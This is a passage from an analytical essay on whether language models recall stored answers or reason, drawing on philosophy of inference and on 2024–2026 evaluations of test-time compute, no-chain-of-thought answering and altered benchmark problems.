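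In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) instead used the expected information as a reward during training. One model learned to write a chain of thought before each question, and another learned to ask directly. Both trained only on animals. The model that reasoned first solved the most games, both with new animals and with plants, celebrities and countries. The direct model improved on animals, but its gains carried over unevenly to the other categories, and on plants it did worse than the untrained model.

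Chain of thought alone doesn't explain this, because letting the untrained model reason first reduced its success in every category. The model had to learn through training how to use the extra text. The trained model took 39 seconds per game, compared with 2,376 for a program that searched over questions as it played, and it won more games in most categories. A similar model trained to guess diseases also asked somewhat better questions in simulated medical interviews. Diagnoses based on its questions were right in 90.2% of cases from unfamiliar specialties, up from 84.8%, but that difference is uncertain because there were only 92 cases.

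A way of working out the next question carried over here, since questions about animals are of little use for identifying a country. But a model rewarded only for telling mammals apart did badly on other animals, because it had learned that asking "Is it a mammal?" provides no information.

### The data ceiling and the mathematics of 2026

One argument in AI safety is that an amortized predictor can't go beyond the solutions in its data. The network learns the distribution of those solutions, and more computation only makes it match that distribution more closely. If the distribution contains no solution to a problem, a network that matches it perfectly won't produce one. By this argument, a model trained on existing mathematics and asked to prove an open conjecture should write what people have already written about it, such as partial results and failed attempts. It would find a proof only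 through an error in matching the distribution, and better training should make such errors rarer.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them a day later, all affected by a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, 2026, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*).

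Solutions to open problems cannot have been in the human data, and some of the ideas in them were also new. OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Most of AI's results are also not counterexamples, which one might expect from a system that just tries many cases. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counts counterexamples as a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

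A reasoning model can write at great length before it answers a single prompt, and so use many forward passes. The manuscripts are therefore evidence about a trained model that also uses test-time compute, and they don't show that a model can settle an open problem by answering immediately.

Reinforcement learning lets a model generate new training data, so the data are not a fixed collection of other people's solutions. A model with a 2% chance of solving some problem will produce about five correct solutions in 256 attempts, and a verifier can pick them out. A training set made from those five is entirely correct, although the model that wrote it is wrong 98% of the time. The next model can therefore far surpass the previous one just by matching its data. Over many rounds and many problems, the data come to include solutions that no person wrote, as happened with AlphaZero's games and AlphaProof's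 proofs. OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models since o1, so its model's data presumably went well beyond human text too.

The argument still holds where no verifier exists, and also where a verifier finds no correct attempt. Roughly nine in ten of the 4,000 problems led to no posted result. If every attempt at a problem fails, checking them adds no solution to the next round's data. The model then has to learn from easier problems that share some of the steps, or someone has to show it a solution.

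## Whether search over learned pieces is reasoning

A verifier can pick out one correct proof among hundreds of failed attempts, but a learned network wrote every line of that proof. It isn't obvious whether finding a proof this way is reasoning. There is a simple argument that all the reasoning happens in the search, and another that no reasoning happens at all.

### From fixed answers to the boundary claim

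The argument for the boundary claim runs as follows.

1. A system recalls an answer if training fixed its answer to the case, and reasons if it works the answer out from the case.
2. Training fixes a policy's answers.
3. Search works answers out.
4. So policies recall and search reasons.

The conclusion follows only if "fixed" means the same thing in the first and second premises. If it means "determined", then a policy that always plays its most probable move is determined, because its weights and the position allow only one output. But so is a search program without randomness, given its weights and search budget. By the first premise that program recalls its move, and by the third it also works the move out, so recalling a move and working it out don't exclude each other. Requiring some randomness wouldn't help, because a policy that samples moves from its own probabilities would then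 not count as recalling them.

If "fixed" instead means "stored", so that the answer existed before the case came up, the word fits a tablebase, but the second premise is false for many of a policy's answers. An eight-digit pocket calculator can add 10^16 different pairs of numbers. Its circuits determine every sum but don't store the sums, and the calculator works each one out by adding digits and carrying. A network's method is usually much less reliable, but the largest ChessBench network solved thousands of puzzles that did not occur in its training data.

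A defender might answer that a policy works nothing out because it never compares the consequences of different moves. But if "working out" just means comparing consequences, the argument is circular. It is also open to challenge from experiments such as those that found routes competing inside the Sokoban network.

The third premise has exceptions too. A chess program that keeps its search tree from the previous move may already have examined the opponent's reply hundreds of times. If it then moves immediately, it is using a stored result, although a search produced that result a few seconds earlier.

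### From retrieved steps to mere retrieval

The opposite argument is just as short.

1. Every step of a search over learned pieces is a retrieval, because a trained network supplies each candidate and each score.
2. A series of retrievals is itself retrieval.
3. So search over learned pieces is only retrieval.

Plato held a similar view of people. In *Meno*, Socrates faces the question of how anyone can look for something they don't know, since they wouldn't recognise it if they found it. Plato's answer is that discovery is recollection of things known in a previous existence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of artificial intelligence, offer a simpler answer in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They argue that to state a problem is to specify a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. People can apply the test to candidates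 they have never seen, so they can recognise a solution they didn't already have.

Suppose someone wants to factor 8,633 and remembers only the prime numbers below 100 and how to divide. They try 2, 3, 5 and so on until the 24th prime, 89, divides it exactly, giving 97. They recalled every prime and every rule of division from memory, but neither the list of primes nor the method of division contains the fact that 89 is a factor of 8,633. They found that by applying the method to the list. A series of retrievals can therefore produce something that none of them retrieved, so the second premise is false.

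The number and the rules of arithmetic already imply the factors, but the check adds information that the person did not yet have in usable form. This is the difference between what Dasgupta calls potential and realized knowledge. Newell and Simon likewise distinguish information a system remembers from information it extracts from the problem, and they note that the remembered information also came originally from problems of that kind.

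How much a check adds depends on what information it uses. In the queen ending from the opening example, Leela's check is itself a learned function, but the two values it returns produce a ranking of the moves only when the program compares them. That ranking will be wrong if the value function is wrong. Beam search gains the least because it uses only the policy's own probabilities.

One part of the argument still holds, which is that a system may have learned the search procedure itself. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) describes OpenAI's o1 as a shift from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning". (Mike Knoop and François Chollet launched ARC Prize, a competition built around puzzles that Chollet designed to be new to any program that attempts them.) But a learned procedure can yield an answer that is new to whoever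 applies it. Most people learned division at school and can use it to find the factors of 8,633 without having memorized them.

A learned procedure can also have a very narrow range. Chollet's example is the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He says the language models of 2024 could decode it for the shifts common in online examples but not for unusual ones. Such a model has learned something separate for each familiar shift, instead of one procedure that takes the shift as an input. Knowing that a model learned its method is therefore of little use until we also know how general the method is.

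### Four hard cases

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that converses by lookup alone. Its programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always responds sensibly. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After the user replies, it keeps only the conversations that begin with all three sentences and picks again. The machine responds sensibly to anything, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". By a rough estimate, the list would contain 10^1500 conversations, but Block's argument requires only that such a machine be logically possible.

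A second version of the machine stores the conversations as a tree, and Block calls it a tree-searcher. It searches only to find its place among prewritten replies and never evaluates them. A defender of the boundary claim can therefore class it as recall, if "search" means comparing candidates for the case at hand and not just looking through a memory.

Block's machine doesn't show that a policy merely recalls. Block considers it unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, and says it would be no more intelligent if a cosmic accident had produced its tapes. On this view, it doesn't matter where the answers came from, which counts against defining recall by what training did. A network's processing is also less elementary than the machine's. Knoop and Chollet point out that a language model with unlimited memory could store a table mapping inputs to outputs. A real one has too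 few parameters for this, so it has to express new functions in terms of pieces of old ones.

Block also describes a chess player, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The moves are brilliant, but the intelligence behind them is the grandmasters'. A network trained on Stockfish's evaluations resembles Jones when it repeats an evaluation from its training data, but in a new position it has no Stockfish evaluation to repeat.

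The boundary claim counts a program that finds proofs by blind enumeration as reasoning, because it generates candidates and checks them. The program generates all strings of symbols, shortest first, and runs each through a proof checker. If the theorem has a proof, the program will eventually find it, but with 50 symbols there are about 10^34 strings of length 20, and checking them at a billion a second would take some 300 quadrillion years. The generator makes no use of the theorem. If any part of the program resembles reasoning, it is the checker, which establishes whether each line of a candidate follows from earlier ones but does not compare alternatives.

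An expert may not need to search. Suppose someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the remaining 62. Trying every arrangement would show that they can't. Newell and Simon contrast this search with noticing that the two missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work.

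Someone who sees this immediately has a reason for the answer without having compared any arrangements. The boundary claim classes the insight as recall and the exhaustive trial as reasoning, which seems backwards. Newell and Simon accept that the insight may involve a search through different ways of representing the board. The claim would then hold for the person who first finds the argument, but not for an expert who sees at a glance that it applies to a new puzzle.

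A memorized derivation can look exactly like an original one. One student might learn the solution of an equation by heart and recite it line by line, while a second works out the same solution without a false start. Block mentions an extreme version of the first case, in which someone with a photographic memory holds a brilliant philosophical conversation that a team of philosophers has scripted. Reciting involves no search, so the boundary claim correctly classes it as recall. But the second student compared no candidates either, so the claim classes that work as recall too. The difference is that the second student's lines depend on the equation and on each other. If the equation had contained a different number, the second student would have written different lines, and the first would have had nothing to recite.

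### Heuristic search

Newell and Simon gave search a central place in their theory of intelligence. Their heuristic search hypothesis is that a system solves problems "by generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure". This definition covers more than comparing candidates. To solve AX + B = CX + D, for example, a program can compare the equation with the required form, X = E, and remove the differences by subtracting CX and B from both sides and then dividing by A − C. A search that tries b branches at each of d steps has b^d paths to examine, but here b is 1, so there is only one path. Newell and Simon still call this search, so in their sense a student who solves an equation directly is searching, and a chain of thought that never backtracks is also a search.

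Newell and Simon hold that a system is intelligent to the extent that it uses the structure of a problem to produce good candidates early, not to the extent that it searches more. They report that chess grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, and that much of a master's skill comes from recognising something like 50,000 patterns and the actions they suggest. A policy that immediately outputs the right move uses structure as fully as possible, so it can be intelligent. But by their definition it isn't solving a problem, because a problem exists only when the generator doesn't immediately produce something that passes the test.

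Leela's tree search fits this theory well. Some of its intelligence lies in the policy that proposes moves, and some in the rule that decides where to search next. A reasoning model also fits if its text builds on partial results and something tests the outcome. Newell and Simon were too pessimistic about brute force in chess, but Stockfish isn't a clear counterexample because it uses many rules to decide what to skip.

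### Learned intuition and brute force

Chollet's position comes closest to the boundary claim. Knoop and Chollet describe a language model as a database of programs, each mapping some set of situations to responses, and a prompt as a way to retrieve one or more of them. Chollet compares such a collection to a road network, which connects only the places it was built for, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect new ones. To build a new program, a system must search combinations of basic operations, and Chollet wants to combine this search with the intuition of a trained network. With 100 possible operations at each step, there are ten billion five-step programs. If a network narrows the choice to five operations per step, 3,125 remain.

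Knoop and Chollet give little credit to search without such guidance. An ARC puzzle gives a few examples of a rule that transforms one grid into another, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per puzzle, tested them on the examples and scored 43%. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of programs. Knoop estimates that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, whereas a person thinks of a couple of possible rules and checks those. In Knoop's view, even beating the benchmark this way would not amount to general intelligence.

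This is a good reason not to call brute force intelligent, but a slow and wasteful reasoner may still be reasoning. It is hard to say how many candidates are too many. Block discusses a similar proposal, that intelligence requires behaving sensibly without the search growing exponentially. People may not meet this standard if it means avoiding exponential growth altogether, since their methods may only postpone it. But if postponing it for long enough is sufficient, some version of the lookup machine might qualify too.

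In December 2024 Chollet, quoted by Simon Willison, described OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, as "deep learning-guided program search". The programs he describes are chains of thought in ordinary language, and the model explores so many of them that a single puzzle can cost thousands of dollars. If Chollet is right, o3 builds new programs as the theory requires, though far less efficiently than a person who checks a couple of ideas. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) names the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves its solution to one puzzle in response to feedback, as the defining theme of 2025. The best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark.

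In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that o3 had scored 75.7% on the original version of the benchmark. That result counts against Chollet's claim, made two months earlier, that language models can't adapt to even slight novelty. His underlying account of intelligence doesn't depend on that claim. He treats an instant answer as retrieving a program, and he values a tree search to the extent that learned guidance keeps it small. A reasoning model meets his standard when it puts together a program it did not already have.

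### Checking an answer and drawing a conclusion

Kambhampati emphasizes verification. In the design that pairs a language model with an outside verifier, the model may generate a plan in any way, because only a sound checker can establish that it is correct. By this standard, an instant answer is a guess, even if it is usually right. A tree search in chess gives a guarantee where the rules settle the result, but elsewhere it relies on the value function's estimates. A reasoning model's answer also remains a guess until it has been reliably checked, however careful its text looks. The maze experiment with unrelated search logs supports this distrust of careful-looking text.

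This standard is hard to fault for deciding which answers to trust, but it doesn't show whether a system reasoned. A sound checker would accept the same proof from a program that blindly enumerates proofs, a student who had memorized it, or a mathematician who had just discovered it.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, looks for the difference in how a thinker arrives at a conclusion. Whenever a habitually depressed person thinks "I am having so much fun", they may go on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but the person hasn't inferred the second from the first. Boghossian proposes that to infer something, a thinker must regard the premises as supporting the conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of that support. He calls this the Taking Condition.

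This condition doesn't require someone to compare alternatives or think slowly. Someone who remembers that it rained last night and concludes that the streets are wet has made an inference, although it took no effort and they considered no other conclusion. Boghossian adds that an inference that becomes automatic with practice is still an inference. But how much someone can infer in a single step depends on the person. An ordinary person can't infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, because without a proof they can't see the axioms as supporting it. Boghossian makes an exception for people like the mathematician Ramanujan, who found many more facts about numbers obvious.

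The condition is hard to spell out. If taking the premises to support the conclusion were just another belief, the thinker would seem to need a further inference to get from that belief to the conclusion, and so on without end. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, responds that the basic cases rest on intuition, and that a general attitude can guide a particular act without further inference. For example, a tennis player who intends to use a backhand whenever the ball comes to the left doesn't have to deduce each stroke. Boghossian holds that in quick inferences, such as the one about the rain, the thinker's aim and view of the evidence are tacit, like a practised user's knowledge of how to operate a phone.

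This theory rules out machines, because Boghossian is interested in inference as something people do and can answer for, and we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning. An instant answer, a tree search and a reasoning model all fail for this same reason, so the theory doesn't support a boundary between them. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose a less demanding account, in which the core of inference is a transition between language-like mental representations that follows rules built into the system's architecture. They hold that such transitions are enough for the implicit kind of taking. A machine might meet this condition, but a neural network does so only if it has such representations and rules, and we can't tell that from its answers alone.

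Even without responsibility, part of the Taking Condition can apply to machines. We can test whether a system gives its answer because of the considerations that support it. Leela's tree search passes because the values it finds determine which move it visits most, and it plays that move. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's network represented the winning line but played something else, so that line did not decide the move. A reasoning model passes when its written steps, or equivalent steps inside the network, lead to its answer, so that changing them could change the answer.

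Boghossian comes closest to the boundary claim when he discusses conclusions that simply come to mind. In his view, a fully rational thinker must ask whether to endorse such a conclusion, and answer by laying out how the premises lead to it. This supports checking an instant answer, but the check consists of following one argument from beginning to end, which a person can do without considering alternatives.

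### Reasoning as a matter of degree

Several of these positions allow for degrees. Boghossian ranks human inferences from those of young children up to fully explicit reasoning, in which the thinker knows which principle justifies the step. Knoop and Chollet describe a spectrum between applying stored programs and creating new ones. The lowest level consists of isolated facts, and the second of functions that interpolate between facts. The third consists of procedures that work for any input, such as a method for adding any two numbers, and the highest is the ability to create such procedures for new problems.

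Even on a spectrum, Block's machine is clearly recall and a mathematician finding a new proof is clearly reasoning. The harder objection is that "more reasoning" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what there is more of. It could be how far the method works beyond familiar cases, how much it uses the problem's structure, or how firmly a check controls the answer. Blind enumeration has a perfect check but makes no use of structure, while the expert with the chessboard uses structure but may check nothing. A single scale would have to weigh these against each other, and none of the theories explains how. Block says only that intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, admits being unable to say more about what that is, and doubts that all intelligent behaviour has one kind of processing in common.

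The view is more useful if it keeps these quantities separate. A policy's instant answer then ranks low when it repeats a training example and higher when it applies a general method to a new position. Tree search adds a check on the policy's answer. This check matters most where the policy is wrong, and its quality depends on the evaluator. A reasoning model has no fixed rank because it may reproduce a familiar proof for one question and search for an unfamiliar one for the next.

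## Tests that separate stored answers from worked-out ones

Evaluators can measure some of these quantities without first agreeing on what reasoning is. Whether a model had stored a correct answer or worked it out is a separate question from whether it had to write anything first. The boundary claim treats these as one question, even though language models sometimes have to write at length before they can recall a fact and sometimes work out an answer without writing any steps.

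To tell which of these happened, an evaluator has to vary either the amount of text the model may write or the problem itself, and see how accuracy changes.

### More room to think

The most common test gives a model the same problems under increasing token limits and plots accuracy against the limit. If accuracy stays flat, either the model had its answers from the start or more text doesn't help it find them. If accuracy rises, computation at answer time helps, though that computation isn't necessarily search.

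Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied this with school competition mathematics and a version of Google's PaLM 2 model. They graded each problem by how often the model solved it in 2,048 attempts. They had the model revise its answers or search over steps with a learned verifier. Using equal total compute, they compared it with a model about 14 times as large that made a single attempt. The smaller model often did better on easy and moderately hard problems. On the hardest ones, extra test-time compute hardly helped, and it was better to spend the compute on training a larger model. As with the exchange rate Jones measured in Hex, the best balance between training and test-time compute also depended on how much the model would be used.

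Newer models can use far more text. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, setting token limits well above the usual ones.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
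| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks in a computer terminal) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, so the gain is about 1.4 problems, and it varied widely between models. The limit on TerminalBench rose by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. HealthBench has the clearest flat curve, since raising the limit about 600 times changed almost nothing.

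Part of the rise elsewhere comes from the scoring. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and one correct answer made the run a success, so the curve is partly a pass@k curve. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 points without it. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered success rates on most benchmarks.

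### Thinking in order to remember

Thinking before answering can also help a model recall what it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it. They then asked about it without the passage, for instance which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Across models, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly.

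The factual questions in *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) need no chain of deductions, so it isn't obvious why thinking helps a model answer them. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the gain came partly from the extra computation and not just from the switch to thinking mode. But no amount of filler matched real thinking. The researchers then took related facts from the model's own thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the model with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k, so thinking had helped largely by producing related facts that made the answer easier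 to recall.

On factual questions, then, a rising curve can come almost entirely from recall. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics partly because they expected the model to have the necessary knowledge already. That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a solver may have to remember a theorem before applying it. An evaluator could check by adding the needed facts to the question and drawing the curve again. Any remaining rise is harder to attribute to recall.

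### No written steps

The opposite test allows no intermediate text. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and asked for only the number. Each prompt contained ten examples in this format, and for Anthropic's models Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:", which left no room for steps. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of the problems this way, about half the 90.6% it solved with up to 12,000 tokens of thinking.

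Text that added no information helped here too. Accuracy rose to 51.0% when the numbers 1 to 300 followed the problem in the prompt, and to 51.2% when the prompt contained the problem five times. The model doesn't write this text, so it can't use it to store partial results in words. As with the unrelated logs in the maze experiment, the extra positions only allow more parallel computation. GPT-4.1 gained little or nothing from either change.

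Some of the correct answers might come from memory, but this can't explain Greenblatt's results on random arithmetic. One of the problems was

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means dividing and rounding down. The answer is 2,034. For this one arrangement of operations, there are more than 10^16 ways to choose the seven numbers. Opus 4.5 answered 46.2% of 3,000 such problems correctly, and 60.4% when the prompt stated each problem ten times. It can't have stored those answers, so its network must have calculated them.

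Greenblatt looked at how accuracy on competition problems varied with difficulty. On three well-known collections, Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of problems correctly without writing out steps, and it was no less accurate on hard problems than on easy ones. This suggests that it had memorized answers. On the 907 problems from less familiar sources, accuracy fell steadily as difficulty rose, as expected if the model was working out the answers.

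In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt converts such results into human working time. Opus 4.5 solved half the problems that would take a strong school competitor about 3.5 minutes, and this time horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the absolute times.

### Stored facts in new combinations

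Many questions require both recall and reasoning. An example is "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium?" A model has to recall that the atomic number is 43, add it to 1900, and recall that George de Hevesy won the 1943 prize. It has probably read both facts many times, but hardly ever this question.

Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) tests models on such chains without letting them write out the steps. The questions combine unrelated facts and have many possible answers, so always guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions with filler, compared with 46% and 18% without it. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-step questions, and no model did much better than chance on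 four-step questions.

Models did better at adding several facts together than at chaining the same number of facts. This fits the limit that a fixed number of layers puts on sequential steps, since a network can look up the terms of a sum in parallel. Recall inside the network is also a bottleneck. When the prompt included tables of the relevant facts and repeated them, Opus 4.5 answered every two-step and three-step question correctly.

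The test can overstate or understate what a model can work out internally. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns thinking off, so Greenblatt began its replies for it and counted any response with visible thinking as wrong. There is still a small chance that it sometimes thought without the service reporting it. A low score, in turn, may reflect the unusual format of a forced instant answer. On sums of two facts, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% with no examples and one statement of the question, but 84.7% when the prompt stated the question five times. A wrong instant answer is therefore weak evidence that the model can't work the problem out internally, while a right answer to a problem that is certainly new is strong evidence that it can. Researchers need probing and patching to find out what internal method the model used.

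### Dividing the credit for progress

When a reasoning model outperforms its base model, it may give better answers at the same length, or it may only make good use of longer text. Toby Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, separates the two. Let B be the base model's score, with answers of average length n₀, and let R(n) be the reasoning model's score at length n. With n₁ as the longest length tested, the total gain is

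R(n₁) − B = [R(n₀) − B] + [R(n₁) − R(n₀)]

The first bracket is the gain at equal length, and the second is the gain from longer text. Ord estimated R(n₀) from a line fitted to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different lengths, and treated the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its base model.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer text | Share from longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
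| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI had earlier credited each source with about half. They compared the base model with the reasoning model with its thinking turned off. Even then, as they noted, the reasoning model wrote about twice as much, so their figure for training includes some benefit from longer text.

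Ord's figures come from one pair of models, and Anthropic has not confirmed that the earlier model was the base. More fundamentally, the two sources of the gain depend on each other. On MATH level 5, the reasoning model used up to 30 times as many tokens. If the base model would have gained nothing from that much extra text, none of the 28 points would have appeared without the training, and one could just as well credit training with all 34. Forcing "Wait" into a base model's text lowered its accuracy, which suggests that this is a real possibility. To find out, an evaluator would also have to measure the base model at length n₁.

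In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more thinking takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He bases this largely on OpenAI's charts for o1, in which 100 times more thinking raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more training raised it from about 33% to 66%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that gains from reinforcement learning largely accompany longer outputs, but doubts the exact ratio. The charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and training methods have improved since.

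Epoch AI also points out that the amount of text needed for a given score falls quickly. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The cost fell only about threefold because the newer model's tokens were more expensive. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar but less regular trend. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks, and on four of them they used fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. A new generation can often do more briefly what the previous one had to write out at length, much as in expert iteration. Any split of the gains between training and thinking time therefore describes a particular pair of models at a particular time, and it doesn't determine how much of either gain comes from stored answers.

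### Changing the problem

An evaluator can test for stored answers directly by changing a familiar problem so that its old answer becomes wrong. A model that repeats the old answer has retrieved it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) combines this test with paraphrasing, since a model that works the problem out should change its answer when the meaning changes but not when only the wording does.

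Altering a problem tests more when the original solution steps no longer work. *GeoLaux* (2025) changed only the numbers in 159 geometry problems. Accuracy didn't change significantly, and the models almost never gave the old answers. This rules out stored answers as the main explanation for their success on these problems, but a model that had memorized a fixed sequence of steps would also pass. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates simple changes, after which the original steps still work, from hard ones, after which they don't. A model that handles only the simple changes has learned a procedure but not when to use it.

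The Monty Hall problem shows how a question's familiar form can mislead a model. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on a version in which switching is wrong, and several still recommended switching.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 riddles and altered versions of them. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and get one each, which is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there are four people. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered each question ten times with thinking off. They were right on 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered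 ones, while 100 human participants were right on 50.5% and 80.5%. The altered riddles were easier for people, so difficulty alone can't explain the models' drop.

Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle to continue. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence of retrieval. But the riddle form also hints at what the questioner wants, and a model trained on thousands of trick questions might reasonably treat this as another, or treat the alteration as a misprint. The researchers reply that the models still failed to check whether this particular question needed a trick. With thinking on, the models might have noticed that it didn't, but the experiment doesn't test this. The alteration also changes the kind of solution required, so the experiment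 measures how well models choose a method more than how well they carry it out.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models, P and Q, each solve 80% of 200 mathematics problems when they can write up to 16,000 tokens. An evaluator then lowers the token limit, forbids written steps, and changes the numbers in every problem so that the old answer is wrong but the same method works.

| Condition | Model P | Model Q |
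|---|---|---|
| Original problems, 16,000 tokens | 80% | 80% |
| Original problems, 1,000 tokens | 76% | 41% |
| Original problems, no written steps | 74% | 22% |
| Easier half, no written steps | 75% | 38% |
| Harder half, no written steps | 73% | 6% |
| Altered problems, no written steps | 30% | 20% |
| Old answer given to an altered problem, no written steps | 40% | 1% |
| Altered problems, 16,000 tokens | 62% | 79% |

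With 200 problems, chance can shift a figure by up to about 7 points either way, so Q's results on original and altered problems are practically the same. Without written steps, P loses 44 points on the altered problems and gives the old answer to 40% of them. P had evidently stored many of the original answers, which also explains why difficulty did not affect its results.

P solves 30% of the altered problems without writing anything, more than Q does, and gains another 32 points from text, though Q does better when both write long solutions. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that P recalls and Q reasons. Q clearly depends on its written text, but the curve doesn't show how. Q might use the text to search among approaches, carry out one long calculation, or recall formulas. Supplying the formulas would test whether Q uses the text to recall them, and changing a written evaluation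 would test whether it uses the text to search.

The shared score of 80% combines answers that a model recalled at once, recalled after thinking, worked out inside the network and worked out in text. We can't calculate the share of each from the score alone, and the shares can differ from problem to problem within the same model. The score also depends on the token limit and on how many answers the evaluator accepts. Placing a model on one side of the boundary would require at least the comparisons below, and the result would hold only for the kind of problem tested.

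| Test | Outcome | What it supports | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger thinking budget | Accuracy rises | Computation at answer time helps | Text also aids recall and allows more attempts |
| Larger thinking budget | Accuracy stays flat | More text adds nothing in this setup | The range of budgets may be too narrow |
| No written steps | Right answers | The model stored them or computed them internally | Only new problems separate the two |
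| No written steps | Wrong answers | The model needs text for these problems | The format may be unfamiliar |
| Split of gains | Improvement at equal length | Training improved the answers themselves | The true base model may be unknown |
| Split of gains | Improvement only with longer text | The model uses text productively | Training may be what makes the text useful |
| Altered problem | Old answer returns | The model retrieved it | The model may take the change for a mistake |
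| Altered problem | Accuracy holds | The method covers the change | A memorized procedure may be enough |
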